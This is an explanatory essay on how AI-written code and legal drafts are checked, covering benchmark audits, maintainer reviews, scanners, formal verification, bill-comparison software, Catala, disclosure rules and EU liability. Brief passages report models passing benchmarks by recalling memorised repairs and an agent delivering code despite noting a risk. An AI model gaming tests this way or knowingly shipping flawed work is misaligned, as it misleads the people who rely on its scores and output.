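Models can also pass by remembering the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original repairs or problem texts. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning log shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A model cannot remember a program that nobody has written yet, so its benchmark score may overstate how well it will write new programs.

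Code that passes good tests may still be rejected by the project it was written for. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the programmers who decide what a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified tasks and 47 human repairs that their projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68 percent of the human repairs, so even experts disagree considerably about what is good enough. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, which turns a raw rate of 34 percent into 50 percent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests.

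The maintainers rejected some of the code because it broke other parts of the program or failed to repair the fault, and some because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so the rejections don't show that half of the code was wrong. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after a maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

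METR found much less evidence than OpenAI that tests reject good code. Its maintainers looked at some of the repairs that had failed the tests for 27 faults, and found a valid repair for only one fault. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's audit chose suspicious tasks and checked whether their tests could reject a correct answer, while METR checked whether tests had actually done so in a small sample.

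These benchmarks use a handful of tests to check a whole repair. Tests are more convincing when there are many of them and the correct behaviour is known from an older program, as in Sumner's port of Bun.

### Scanners and AI reviewers

Static analysis means scanning code without running it. To check the running club's search box, a scanner would mark whatever a visitor types as untrusted and follow it through the program. It would raise an alarm if that text became part of a database command, but it would accept the version with the placeholder. The scanner doesn't need expected answers, and it can examine parts of a program that no test runs.

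Automatic checking finds only the kinds of mistake that its rules describe. A scanner looking for unsafe database commands would have found nothing wrong with Moltbook's code, because the problem was a missing access rule. Only someone who knows the site can say who should be allowed to read which records.

Scanners also raise false alarms. Computer scientists have proved that no tool can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way, so every scanner must miss some flaws, flag some safe code or leave some cases undecided. Even a low false-alarm rate can waste a lot of time when most code is safe. Suppose that 20 of a program's 1,000 functions have a flaw, and a scanner catches 80 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. It will raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Programmers who find about six false alarms for every real flaw will be tempted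 to ignore later alarms.

An AI reviewer is a model that reads a proposed change and comments on it. It can find problems that nobody has written a rule for, such as the login code with the comment "just log them in". Results so far are mixed. Anthropic's reviewer would have missed most of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, and Deng and colleagues had to discard most of their AI auditors' reports, including duplicates and false alarms.

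The SWE-bench Pro audit compares AI reviewers with people at checking tests and task descriptions, not finished programs. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and this process marked 200 as broken. Engineers, working five to a task, marked 249. The gap was widest for tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 percent. To spot a weak test, a reviewer has to think of a case it misses. OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative, though the engineers may also have been too strict. Neither group looked for problems in the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

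A reviewer based on the same model as the author is likely to miss more flaws than one based on an unrelated model. If a model leaves out the fake password check because it hasn't learned that the timing of a reply can give away usernames, asking it to review the code will not teach it that. Suppose its program has 100 flaws, 60 from gaps like this in its training and 40 from slips. A reviewer based on an unrelated model that catches 70 percent of both kinds would miss 30. A reviewer based on the same model might catch 70 percent of the slips and none of the other flaws, and so miss 72.

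Deng and colleagues' experiment partly supports this, since telling the agent to review its own changes hardly reduced how often old flaws came back. But shared gaps in knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the agent sometimes noted the risk and delivered the code anyway. A model from another company might have different gaps, though some would probably overlap, since the companies train on much of the same public code.

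### Proving a program correct

Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee than tests or scanners. It is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Take an invented housing benefit of €300 a month, from which the state deducts half of whatever a person earns above €1,000. A model might write:

```python
benefit = 300 - 0.5 * (earnings - 1000)
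```

The programmer specifies that for any earnings of zero or more, the benefit must lie between €0 and €300. A verification tool looks for an input that violates this and finds two kinds. Someone who earns €1,700 would get minus €50, and someone who earns €600 would get €500. The model then corrects the program:

```python
excess = max(0, earnings - 1000)
benefit = max(0, 300 - 0.5 * excess)
```

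Here `max` picks the larger of two numbers. The proof has three steps:

1. The excess is the larger of zero and another number, so it is never negative.
2. Subtracting half of it from 300 therefore never gives more than 300.
3. The benefit is the larger of zero and a number no greater than 300, so it lies between 0 and 300.

None of the steps depends on the person's income, so the result holds for every income, including those no tester would think to try.

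A model can write both the program and its proof. Its failed attempts only waste computing time, because a separate checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes such a system for law, in which an LLM translates statutes into a formal language and a small program, independent of the LLM, serves as the checker. People then need to trust only the small program, which they can examine closely.

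The checker can't tell whether the specification is the right one. This program also satisfies it:

```python
benefit = 0
```

A program that pays everyone €0 meets a specification that the benefit must always be between €0 and €300. The programmer could add that a person with no earnings must get €300, but a program that pays €300 to people without earnings and nothing to anyone else would still pass. To rule out every wrong program, the specification has to state the benefit for every income. It then effectively repeats the benefit rule, and someone still has to compare it with the statute.

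That comparison can fail because of a single word. Suppose a couple who each earn €1,000 apply for one housing benefit. If the law counts only the applicant's earnings, they get €300. If it counts the whole household's, they are €1,000 over the limit and get nothing. A programmer who specifies the wrong kind of earnings can produce a valid proof that the program matches its specification, even though the program pays the wrong people. Verification still helps, because reviewers can concentrate on the specification, which is often much shorter than the program.

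### Checking whether an amendment fits the law

The most useful automatic check in regular use for bills is modest. Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills* (2019) reports that, after a 2019 hearing on congressional modernisation, Republican congressman Tom Graves complained that one line of a bill can say "strike this" and "it could be striking 100 pages of current law". He hoped technology could help lawmakers avoid such surprises.

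The House's Comparative Print Suite shows how the law would read after an amendment. House rules have required committees to prepare such comparisons since 1929, and preparing one for a large bill used to take experts weeks. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz (2023), who helped build the software, explain how it works in *Executing United States Bills into Law*. It looks for phrases such as "is amended", translates the citation and the instruction into a formal language, retrieves the cited text and makes the change.

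In one of their examples, a bill strikes the word "or" at the end of a subparagraph. If the software can't find an "or" there, it reports an error. It also gives a warning or an error if a bill strikes "President" from a provision where the word appears several times, unless the bill adds "each place it appears". A human reader might guess which occurrence the drafter meant and never notice the ambiguity.

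Mador-Haim and Hershowitz ran the software on 194,151 amendments from bills in the Congress of 2021–22.

| Result | Amendments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software translated the instruction | 183,481 | 94.5% |
| Software could not find the cited law | 23,976 | 12.35% |
| Software found the law but could not make the change | 21,905 | 11.28% |
| Software completed the change | 134,254 | 69.15% |

The software could not apply three in ten amendments, but most of the cited laws it failed to find were missing from its database. When it found the law but couldn't make the change, the cause was either faulty data or a drafting mistake such as a typing error, and the figures don't separate the two. A lawyer can therefore use an error message to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove that the draft is wrong.

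Hershowitz told Politico that with this tool "There's no hallucinations", according to The Next Web. He has an interest in praising it, but the design partly supports his claim, because the software stops when it can't place a change. An LLM asked to apply an amendment can return a complete and fluent text even if it has misplaced the new words. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Prior and colleagues that LLMs produced exactly the right text in only half of single amendment steps on German statutes.

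The suite is better at catching bad deletions than bad insertions. An instruction to strike certain words fails if the words aren't in the cited section. An instruction to add a sentence at the end of a section can succeed in any section that exists, so a chatbot's wrong citation could pass unnoticed. The software also wouldn't flag a definition of "State" that leaves out Washington, D.C. It would show the new definition in its place in the law, and a reader would have to notice the omission.

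The comparison is also much quicker than doing the work by hand. In the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2020), a committee lawyer reports that the program took 10 seconds to do what had taken 45 minutes the night before. According to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026), all House staff can compare two versions of a bill, but only the drafting office and just over 400 other staff appear to have the full edition, which compares a bill with existing law and requires an online course. More than 70 Senate staff have access through a trial. Many of the reported errors in chatbot drafts concern citations, so it would make sense to give the full edition to anyone who drafts with a chatbot.

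### A benefit rule in Catala

Rules as code is the practice of writing a legal rule as a program that can apply it. Most tax software does this only loosely. Communications of the ACM quotes the law professor Sarah Lawsky as saying that such software "does not formalize statutes in a meaningful way", and explains that government tax forms are not a direct translation of the law.

Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed the programming language Catala to follow the law more closely. *Catala* (2021) describes how each paragraph of a statute gets its own piece of code, so a lawyer and a programmer can check the statute and the code side by side. The three researchers tested the language on French family benefits and parts of the US tax code.

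Statutes tend to state a general rule and add exceptions later, and Catala has the same structure. Suppose that paragraph 1 of the housing law sets the benefit at €300 and paragraph 2 makes an exception for people who earn more than €1,000. In slightly simplified Catala, the law would look like this:

```text
# Paragraph 1
label basic_amount
definition benefit equals €300

# Paragraph 2
exception basic_amount
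definition benefit
  under condition earnings > €1,000
  consequence equals max(€0, €300 - 0.5 * (earnings - €1,000))
```

Now suppose a legislator adds paragraph 3, which gives students €200, as another exception to paragraph 1. A student who earns €1,400 would get €100 under paragraph 2 and €200 under paragraph 3. In an ordinary programming language, the programmer would have to choose which condition to check first and might settle the conflict without noticing it. Catala reports an error, because the law doesn't specify which exception takes priority. If the drafters run this case before the vote, they can fix the statute itself.

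*CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that automatically finds test cases such as the working student. It runs a Catala program on one set of facts, notes which conditions those facts failed to meet, and calculates new facts that would meet them. Starting with a non-student who earns €500, it would soon try someone earning more than €1,000, then a student, then a student earning more than €1,000. On Catala versions of real French and US laws, the tool generated hundreds of thousands of different test cases in less than seven hours of processor time. It detects conflicts between rules automatically, but to find a wrong amount, someone must still work out the right one from the statute.

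Writing Catala by hand takes hours for each section of tax law, so researchers have tried using LLMs. *Large Language Models for Executable Tax Code Generation* (2024) reports that better prompts and documentation helped models write Catala that compiles, but the models had many difficulties reasoning about the tax code. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) tested models on 89 French provisions, mostly about benefits and taxes. GPT-4.1 wrote grammatically valid Catala for 2.2 percent of the provisions with no examples to follow, 46.1 percent with one example and 88.8 percent with sixteen. Two smaller models reached 93.3 percent after extra training on Catala.

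*Closing the Loop* overstates the 88.8 percent result by citing it as evidence that the feasibility of such translation "has been empirically established". Valid grammar means only that a computer can read the code. If a model wrote "earnings < €1,000" in paragraph 2, the grammar would be valid, but someone who earns €600 would get €500 and someone who earns €1,700 would keep the full €300.

The errors that Lorenzo and colleagues describe are of this more serious kind. In one housing-benefit provision, a person's translation applied a figure of €8,181 from 1 January 2023 until the end of September. A model's translation applied the same figure until 31 December, so anyone whose benefit depended on it in the last three months of the year could have received the wrong amount. In another case, the model left out an exception that began with "except in the case of" and added a starting date that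 the law didn't contain. Some of the missing dates were not in the paragraph the model received, so it had no source for them, but it could have left them blank.

The scoring is also weak because it compares the model's wording with a person's. It marked one model down for writing "up to and including 30 April" where the person had written "before 1 May". Lorenzo and colleagues suggest using the output as a first draft for a lawyer and a programmer to correct together, which seems right. Current models would probably do better than the older ones they tested, but even a better model could not supply a missing date.

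### Laws without a full specification

A lawyer who checks a legal program against their own understanding of the law may be checking only whether the two match. Bae avoided this by comparing a program's answers with companies' annual reports. Korean companies state in these reports whether they count as small or medium-sized enterprises, a status that affects their taxes and access to public contracts. Bae wrote the rules for this status as a program and compared its answers with 10,901 such statements from 2015 to 2023. They agreed in 89.1 percent of cases. Many of the mismatches seem to have occurred because the program lacked facts such as who owned the company.

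When Korea tightened the size limits in 2015, a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Bae's program agreed with only 83 to 86 percent of the companies' statements for 2015 to 2017 without that provision, and with 89 to 90 percent once it and a related rule were included. The provision is not in the main text of the law, so a model given only the main text will apply the new limits too early.

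One sentence in the same provision has two plausible meanings. A company that outgrows the limits normally keeps its small-company status for three more years, but the sentence denies this to companies protected by the transition. It could deny them the three years only while the protection lasts, or permanently. Bae found no official interpretation or court decision that settles the question. The companies' own statements fit the stricter meaning in 130 of the 189 cases where the choice of meaning made a difference, and the other meaning in 59. This is evidence of practice rather than of law, since the companies could be wrong. A program has to use one meaning, and a model writing it may choose one without mentioning the other.

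Bae also had four LLMs, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, write the rules from different selections of the law. No selection was best for all four. For three of them, a method for finding the relevant provisions seemed to help more when Bae graded the results against his own program than against the companies' statements. These comparisons were exploratory, and part of the difference follows from how he set them up, but they show how grading against one's own reading of the law can make a system look better than it is.

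Some legal terms have no fixed meaning to encode. Suppose a law requires landlords to repair broken heating "within a reasonable time". A programmer could encode this as 14 days. In July that might be fair, but in January a family with a newborn could reasonably expect a repair the next day. The program would pass all its tests and could meet a formal specification, but the programmer would have replaced the legislature's rule with a different one. Legislators use such terms because they can't foresee every case, and they expect officials and judges to decide what the terms mean in each one.

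Officials can change how they apply a vague legal standard even when its wording stays the same. German rules set a minimum number of certain procedures that a hospital must perform, and insurers can challenge a hospital's claim that it will reach the minimum if they have "justified substantial doubts". In Bae's data on four years of these decisions, the share of hospitals below the minimum that were still entitled to perform the procedure rose from 34 to 64 percent. Bae attributes this to changes in how the standard was applied. A program that matched the insurers' decisions in the first year would have gotten many of them wrong by the last year.

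A different difficulty arises when legislators disagree about a law's purpose. Some may vote for the housing benefit to reduce homelessness, others to help people who have just started work, and they may have settled on €300 because neither side could get its preferred amount. A programmer then has no agreed purpose from which to work out the correct benefit. The legislators agreed only on the text, and a check against the text can't show that the text itself is a mistake.

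They may still agree on narrower requirements, and a computer can check those. One is that nobody should end up poorer by earning more. The housing benefit meets this requirement, because a person who earns another €100 loses only €50 of the benefit. Suppose a separate law takes away €60 of childcare support for each extra €100 earned. That law also meets the requirement on its own, but a parent who receives both benefits and earns another €100 loses €110 in benefits. A verification tool that has both laws as code could find this case before the second law passes.

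## Disclosure, sign-off and liability

Automatic checks can't determine whether a text does what its sponsors ought to want, so a person has to answer for it. Some rules meant to ensure this require people to disclose that they used a model. Others open the prompts or the model to inspection, require a named person to take responsibility, or make companies pay for harm. For bills and regulations, most of these rules are still advice or proposals. For software, the EU has passed two binding laws, and manufacturers have had to meet the first duties under one of them since September 2026.

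### Saying that a model was used

Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer-advocacy group, wants federal agencies to disclose when and how they use AI in rulemaking, and which system they use. It also wants them to label every document that AI produced in whole or in part, and to explain in plain language how the system affects the public. These are fallback demands, since Skerry, who sets them out in the memo *Don't Believe the Hype*, opposes AI at every stage of rulemaking. She argues that checking a record compiled by a model would probably take longer than having experts compile it, because the checkers must verify each item and look for anything the model missed.

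Congress has imposed one narrower duty, in a law of December 2022 that requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses. HUD's inventory omits SweetREX, DOGE's tool for repealing rules, so the public has learned little from the duty in the case where it mattered most. Inventories also list tools rather than decisions, so a railway could not learn from even a complete one whether Gemini wrote the rule on inspecting its brakes.

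The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure but can't compel them. In *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023), ACUS asks agencies to disclose whether and how they use algorithmic tools to find existing rules that need changing. If a tool's analysis leads to a new rulemaking, the agency should explain what the tool contributed. But the advice covers only fairly simple jobs, such as finding outdated rules, typing errors and wrong cross-references. ACUS left out identifying rules to eliminate in order to reduce burdens, because the risks and benefits were still unclear. Two years later, DOGE built SweetREX for more or less that task.

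In June 2026 the Conference adopted advice on how to write preambles, which would be the natural place to disclose a model's role. The summary in ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* does not mention AI. Adding it would be a small change, because the Conference has already encouraged agencies to consider discussing their use of contractors in a rule's preamble, and a model that drafts a rule does work that an agency might otherwise have hired a contractor to do.

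The law may already require agencies to disclose some uses of language models. According to an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, courts have long understood the Administrative Procedure Act to require agencies to reveal the "critical factual material" behind a proposed rule, including assumptions and data. This duty, if it exists for language models, probably applies when a model reads 50,000 comments and reports that 80 percent of them support the rule, because that report looks like data. It probably doesn't apply when a model only smooths the sentences of a preamble that an engineer wrote, since the agency seems to have withheld no critical fact. Using a model for drafting falls somewhere between these two cases.

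The EU's AI Act does not class legislative drafting as a high-risk use, so a ministry could have a model write a statute without triggering the Act's heaviest duties. The Act lists most high-risk uses in an annex under eight headings. The last heading, "administration of justice and democratic processes", covers only two kinds of system. One helps judges or arbitrators to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case, so a similar model sold to courts for applying the ministry's statute would trigger the high-risk duties. The other is meant to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. The European Commission may add uses to the annex within the existing headings if they are at least as risky as those already listed, so it could perhaps bring in legislative drafting without a new act.

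Under another article of the AI Act, people who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Next Web complains that the labelling rules are uneven, because an AI-written article can go without a label while a proofread email needs one. The exception makes some sense, since readers care more about whether anyone checked the text than about whether a person wrote it. But the provision doesn't define how close the review must be. South Africa's Cabinet twice approved a draft policy with invented references, and a European government in the same position could argue that its draft had gone through human review.

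Disclosure might have helped in Porto Alegre, where councillors voted on a text they believed a colleague had thought through. It might also have helped the Alaska school board, since a member who knew a chatbot had found the citations could have tried to look one up. It probably would not have saved the humanities grants, because DOGE overruled the acting chairman's objections.

### Why people would rather not say

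AI use still carries a stigma in Congress, so people have reasons to hide it. Commenting on Anna Paulina Luna's pasted summary, The Philadelphia Inquirer remarks that her staffer's only mistake was leaving Claude's name visible. The lesson for other offices is to delete the name, and people will draw the same lesson from a disclosure rule that embarrasses those who obey it. A label that only some people use can be worse than no label.

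Suppose a drafting office receives 100 bills written by models and 100 written by people. Ten of the AI drafts and two of the human drafts have a serious fault. If the lawyers read everything at the same pace and catch 60 percent of the faulty bills, about five get through. Now suppose every AI draft is correctly labeled as AI-written. The lawyers read those more slowly and catch 80 percent of the faulty ones, and read the others faster and catch 40 percent. About three faulty bills get through. But if half of the AI drafts, including five of the faulty ones, arrive without a label, the lawyers read them at the faster pace, and about five faulty bills get through again. The lawyers would have time left over because they have fewer bills to read slowly, but they would have to suspect that labels were missing to put that time to use.

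Labeling a text as AI-drafted also doesn't improve it. If Alaska's education department had printed "drafted with AI" at the top of its resolution, the claim about phones and academic results would have been just as unsupported. And as more people use models for some part of their work, a label with no further detail will appear on nearly everything, and readers will learn nothing from it.

A House committee has written a more useful disclosure. Alder, a reporter for FedScoop, describes a footnote in one of the committee's reports on AI. According to the footnote, people wrote the early drafts, an AI tool then helped with clarity and succinctness, and people did the later reviews and approvals. Readers can infer that the model probably did not supply the facts. A bill could carry a similar note naming who checked its definitions and who looked up each citation. Falsifying such a note would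 be harder than omitting a label, because a named person would have to claim work they had not done.

### Opening the prompts and the model

Another group of proposals would let outsiders see how a text was produced. Lucas Thevenard, a scholar at George Washington University, has proposed a framework for agencies that use AI to analyse public comments. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* reports that he wants them to publish their prompts and methods, keep people involved in the review and audit the results regularly; no rule requires agencies to do any of this.

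*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay on the website of the Harvard Journal on Legislation, more modestly suggests that the agency's own reviewers should see the prompts, because models tend to give users what they seem to want. "What are the arguments for and against inspecting tank-car brakes once a year?" and "Explain why inspecting tank-car brakes once a year is safe" could both produce a confident page in favour of yearly inspections. A reviewer who sees only the page can't tell which prompt led to it. If it was the second, the reviewer should ask what the arguments against would have been.

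The acting chairman in the humanities grants case could have seen almost at once from the prompt that the question put to ChatGPT was far too broad. Prompts would have been less useful in South Africa, where searching for the titles was the surest way to find the false references.

Publishing prompts has its own difficulties. The same prompt can produce different answers, so an agency would have to keep the outputs and record which version of the model it used. A long drafting session might contain hundreds of prompts, which few outsiders would read. An official who expects publication could also work out the argument in private and then enter a neutral prompt for the record. Showing the prompts to a colleague avoids some of these problems, because the colleague can ask questions.

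Some lawyers want to go further and inspect the model itself. Yale Journal on Regulation's *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, explains why the government's normal way of buying software makes this difficult. Under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies must buy commercial products where suitable ones exist, largely on the terms other customers get. A company that buys access to Gemini doesn't receive Google's training data or internal logs, so an agency that buys it under Part 12 can ask for them but has no good way to insist. For AI that supports regulatory decisions, Goodwin and Salem recommend Part 15, which takes longer but lets the agency negotiate its own terms. Those could include audits and information about training.

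The White House has tried to address the problem through instructions to agencies. Under President Biden, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to require documentation from AI vendors in some circumstances. Under President Trump, it replaced those instructions with a memorandum focused more on privacy, government data and buying American. Neither binds a vendor unless an agency includes the terms in a contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a clause that would bind vendors directly. The clause covers ideological bias and control of data, among other things. Technology companies objected that it was vague and threatened their intellectual property.

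Goodwin and Salem worry that a model may have absorbed prejudices from its training text that an agency could not lawfully take into account. That is a serious concern if the model decides which rules to repeal. But training data would be little help with drafting errors. Nobody could learn from it why a definition of "State" left out the District of Columbia, and a lawyer who reads the definition doesn't need to know. A contract that guaranteed the agency a full record of its prompts, the answers and the model version would help more with such errors and be much easier to negotiate.

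### Rules for legislators and officials

The US House of Representatives' AI policy took effect on 28 August 2024, according to ExecutiveGov. The House's chief administrative officer assesses each AI tool, and the Committee on House Administration approves it for defined uses. The committee publicly announced the policy three weeks later in *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024), which calls it a foundation to build on. According to the announcement, the policy lists permitted and prohibited uses and provides for an inventory of how the House uses AI.

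The prohibited uses include finalising legislation with a chatbot, making personnel decisions with it and giving it constituents' information. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a staffer who breaks the rules could lose access to the tools, be suspended or dismissed, and even be fined or imprisoned. But violations come to light mainly if staffers report their colleagues or themselves, and there is no sign that anyone has enforced the rules.

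It is also unclear what the ban on finalising requires. If a staffer has Copilot write a whole amendment and then changes one comma, a person has made the final edit, but nobody has properly reviewed the text. A rule that a named staffer must confirm having checked each definition and citation would be stricter about review, while still letting people use any tool they liked.

Many congressional staff don't know the rules that apply to them. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that staff at every training she had given on Capitol Hill said they were unsure what was permitted. She has some interest in making this claim, since she works for the POPVOX Foundation, which trains congressional staff, and was asking for a new House training office, but the Post's interviews support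 her account. The two chambers also approve different tools. AEI notes that the Senate allows ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot but not Claude, and that the IT offices avoid telling members how to use them because each member is supposed to set the limits for their own staff.

Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, lets her staff use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. Staff must take training, and her office carries out unannounced spot checks. Few other AI rules for legislators include any inspection. A spot check on the right day could have caught Luna's pasted summary, but even an attentive senator can't inspect the drafts lobbyists send her.

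The House is stricter with the lawyers who repair the drafts. According to Charlotte Lee, they can't use commercial AI, though "ban" may be too strong a word while the office is evaluating Copilot with the House's permission. Lee is right that the arrangement is lopsided. Wilson asked Congress for $50,000 to compare at least two AI tools, with the office's lawyers leading the tests. Some caution is reasonable here, since the lawyers are the last expert readers and nobody after them is likely to catch their mistakes. But they could safely use a model to look for faults in a draft that they also read themselves. Norma Torres, a member of the committee that approves such tools, told Politico that responsibility for a bill rests with members and their staff and "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot".

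International guidance is gentler still. In December 2024, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the worldwide organisation of national parliaments, published non-binding guidelines on AI. IPU (2024) recommends starting with small pilot projects, choosing uses with manageable risks and keeping strong human oversight, with AI augmenting human decisions rather than replacing them. Its checklist tells parliaments to establish rules for disclosing AI use in legislative processes. The IPU also expects parliaments to draft with AI, since it lists tools for writing bills and managing amendments among the uses that parliaments have shared. A parliament that followed the guidelines would have had a disclosure rule for cases like Ramiro Rosário's, which Porto Alegre's council lacked.

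The United Arab Emirates has stated principles for its own system, including human oversight, transparency, and secure and ethical use. Pinsent Masons quotes one of its lawyers, Marie Chowdhry, who reads the government's white paper as keeping an authorised human in command at every critical point. She infers that the government has audit trails and kill switches in mind. An audit trail showing who changed each sentence and what the model had proposed would be more useful than the general principles, but so far she has only inferred that the government intends to have one. No published account shows the principles being applied to a law.

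All of these rules assume that the person who approves a text has time to read it. According to a second article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, DOGE proposed giving a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated proposal for deregulation. The Harvard essay would instead limit an agency's use of AI to what its staff have the capacity to review. Senior staff would give an extra review to anything that shapes the substance of a rule, and the agency would avoid using AI for tasks that take as much effort to check as to do. A lawyer can check whether a model has described one court decision correctly, but to check a claim that a rule is consistent with all relevant decisions, she would have to redo the research. No agency has adopted this limit as a binding rule. If the Department of Transportation did, it could accept its 20-minute drafts only as fast as its remaining experts could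 read them.

### Open-source projects

Volunteers and companies develop open-source software in public and let anyone reuse it. Their projects receive code from strangers, so they have had to decide quickly what to do about code written by language models. Some projects refuse it, and others accept it if the person submitting it takes responsibility for it.

In April 2024, the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned any contribution created with the help of AI tools that process natural language, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The ban covers what people write for Gentoo itself. Gentoo still distributes outside programs whose developers used AI, so its users can receive generated code.

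QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, adopted a similar ban in 2025, for a legal reason. Like many projects, it requires contributors to sign a Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. A model may reproduce code from its training data, and courts have not settled who owns what it writes. QEMU's maintainers concluded that contributors can't confidently sign the certificate for model-written code, so they decline anything they believe came from a model. People may still use AI for research or debugging if they don't submit its output.

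The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, accept AI-assisted code on conditions. Under their documented rules, an AI agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a change, because only a human can make that certification. The person who submits the change must review all the generated code, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line should name the tool and model version.

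| Project | AI-written contributions | What the contributor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Forbidden | Write the contribution without AI tools |
| QEMU | Declined | Keep AI output out of the submission |
| Linux kernel | Accepted | Review the code, sign for it and name the tool |

An episode from 2025 shows why kernel developers are asked to name the tool they used. Sasha Levin, an experienced kernel developer, submitted a change that a model had written in full, including its description. He had reviewed and tested it, but Steven Rostedt, the maintainer who accepted it, did not know that a model had written it. Rostedt said later that if he had known, he would have examined the change a little more thoroughly and found a very minor mistake. One small mistake proves little about AI code in general, but Rostedt's account is direct evidence that disclosure can change how carefully an expert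 reviews code. Without such evidence, the argument for labels has to assume this effect.

Maintainers cannot reliably recognise generated code, so a ban depends on contributors' honesty, and anyone who has used a model must hide it to get a change accepted. The kernel's rule gives them less reason to lie. But a ban saves time. A volunteer with one free evening a week can reject a suspicious 3,000-line submission without reading it, whereas under the kernel's rule someone may first have to find out whether the person who signed it understands it. I expect a ban to be the better choice for a small project with few reviewers, at least until someone offers to help review.

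A signature also guarantees less than it appears to. The signer certifies the right to submit the code, not its quality, and open-source licences normally disclaim any warranty. If a signed change is faulty, its author usually loses nothing but some reputation. The rule also works only in projects with at least two people, because someone has to ask the author whether he reviewed the code. Nobody was in a position to ask Moltbook's founder, who could not honestly have said that he had.

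### Senior sign-off in companies

A company can demand more, because it pays the people who sign. Amazon, for example, made peer review mandatory for access to production systems after the December 2025 interruption. It denies requiring senior approval of junior engineers' AI-assisted changes. That requirement is so far only an idea, though many managers have presumably considered it.

Peer review would have had a fair chance of preventing the December interruption, because a second engineer who saw a proposal to delete and recreate a live environment would probably have asked why. Peer review would not have helped with the bad advice drawn from the old wiki, unless the reviewer happened to know the page was out of date.

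Senior sign-off, like other human oversight, is limited by time. Suppose a senior engineer supervises six juniors, each of whom submits three AI-assisted changes a day. If reading a change properly takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all would take six hours a day and leave the senior engineer little time for anything else. Either the team must submit fewer changes, or the senior engineer will approve them faster. A manager can tell which has happened by comparing the number of approvals with the hours available for review, and the comparison is worth making before an outage.

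Requiring a senior engineer's signature does give one person a reason to refuse a change. A junior engineer under pressure to use AI may not feel able to hold back code that passes its tests. The signature is a meaningful check if the senior engineer can refuse without having to prove that the code is wrong, but it will soon stop being one if refusals count against the team's productivity target.

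### Who pays for faulty software in the EU

Two EU laws replace some of these voluntary promises with legal duties. Neither depends on who or what wrote the code.

| | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compensates people whom a defective product has harmed | Requires manufacturers to make products secure and keep them so |
| Dates | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
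| Who answers | The manufacturer, or in some cases a component maker, importer or seller | Mainly the manufacturer |
| Who enforces it | Courts, when an injured person claims | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover |
| Free software | Exempt if developed and supplied outside commercial activity | Exempt if not supplied commercially, with light duties for some supporting organisations |

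The Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 and expressly defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and older products stay under the old rules. Liability is strict, so an injured person need not show that the company was careless.

Suppose a company sells an app that controls electric heaters, and a model wrote the part that switches them off. In 2027 a fault leaves a heater on overnight, and the fire injures a tenant and destroys her furniture. She has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The company can't avoid liability by showing that a model wrote the code or that three engineers had approved it. It could do so by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge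 of the time, but not if the defect was an ordinary bug that a test would have found. A contract can't exclude this liability to the injured person. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume that the app was defective.

A person who sells a vibe-coded app can count as its manufacturer even if they never read the code. It is less clear whether the company behind the coding model could also be liable, and a court will have to decide. The directive covers makers of components, and generated code ends up inside the finished product. But the directive also treats mere source code as information, which it does not count as a product.

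Under the directive, a person can claim for injury, for damaged private property and for the destruction or corruption of data that they did not use professionally, but not for purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. Most of the incidents described earlier would therefore fall outside it. Moltbook's leak was a privacy breach, and Jason Lemkin's deleted database held business data. If the running club's site leaks its members' phone numbers, the members would have to claim under the EU's data-protection law, which allows compensation from organisations that mishandle personal data.

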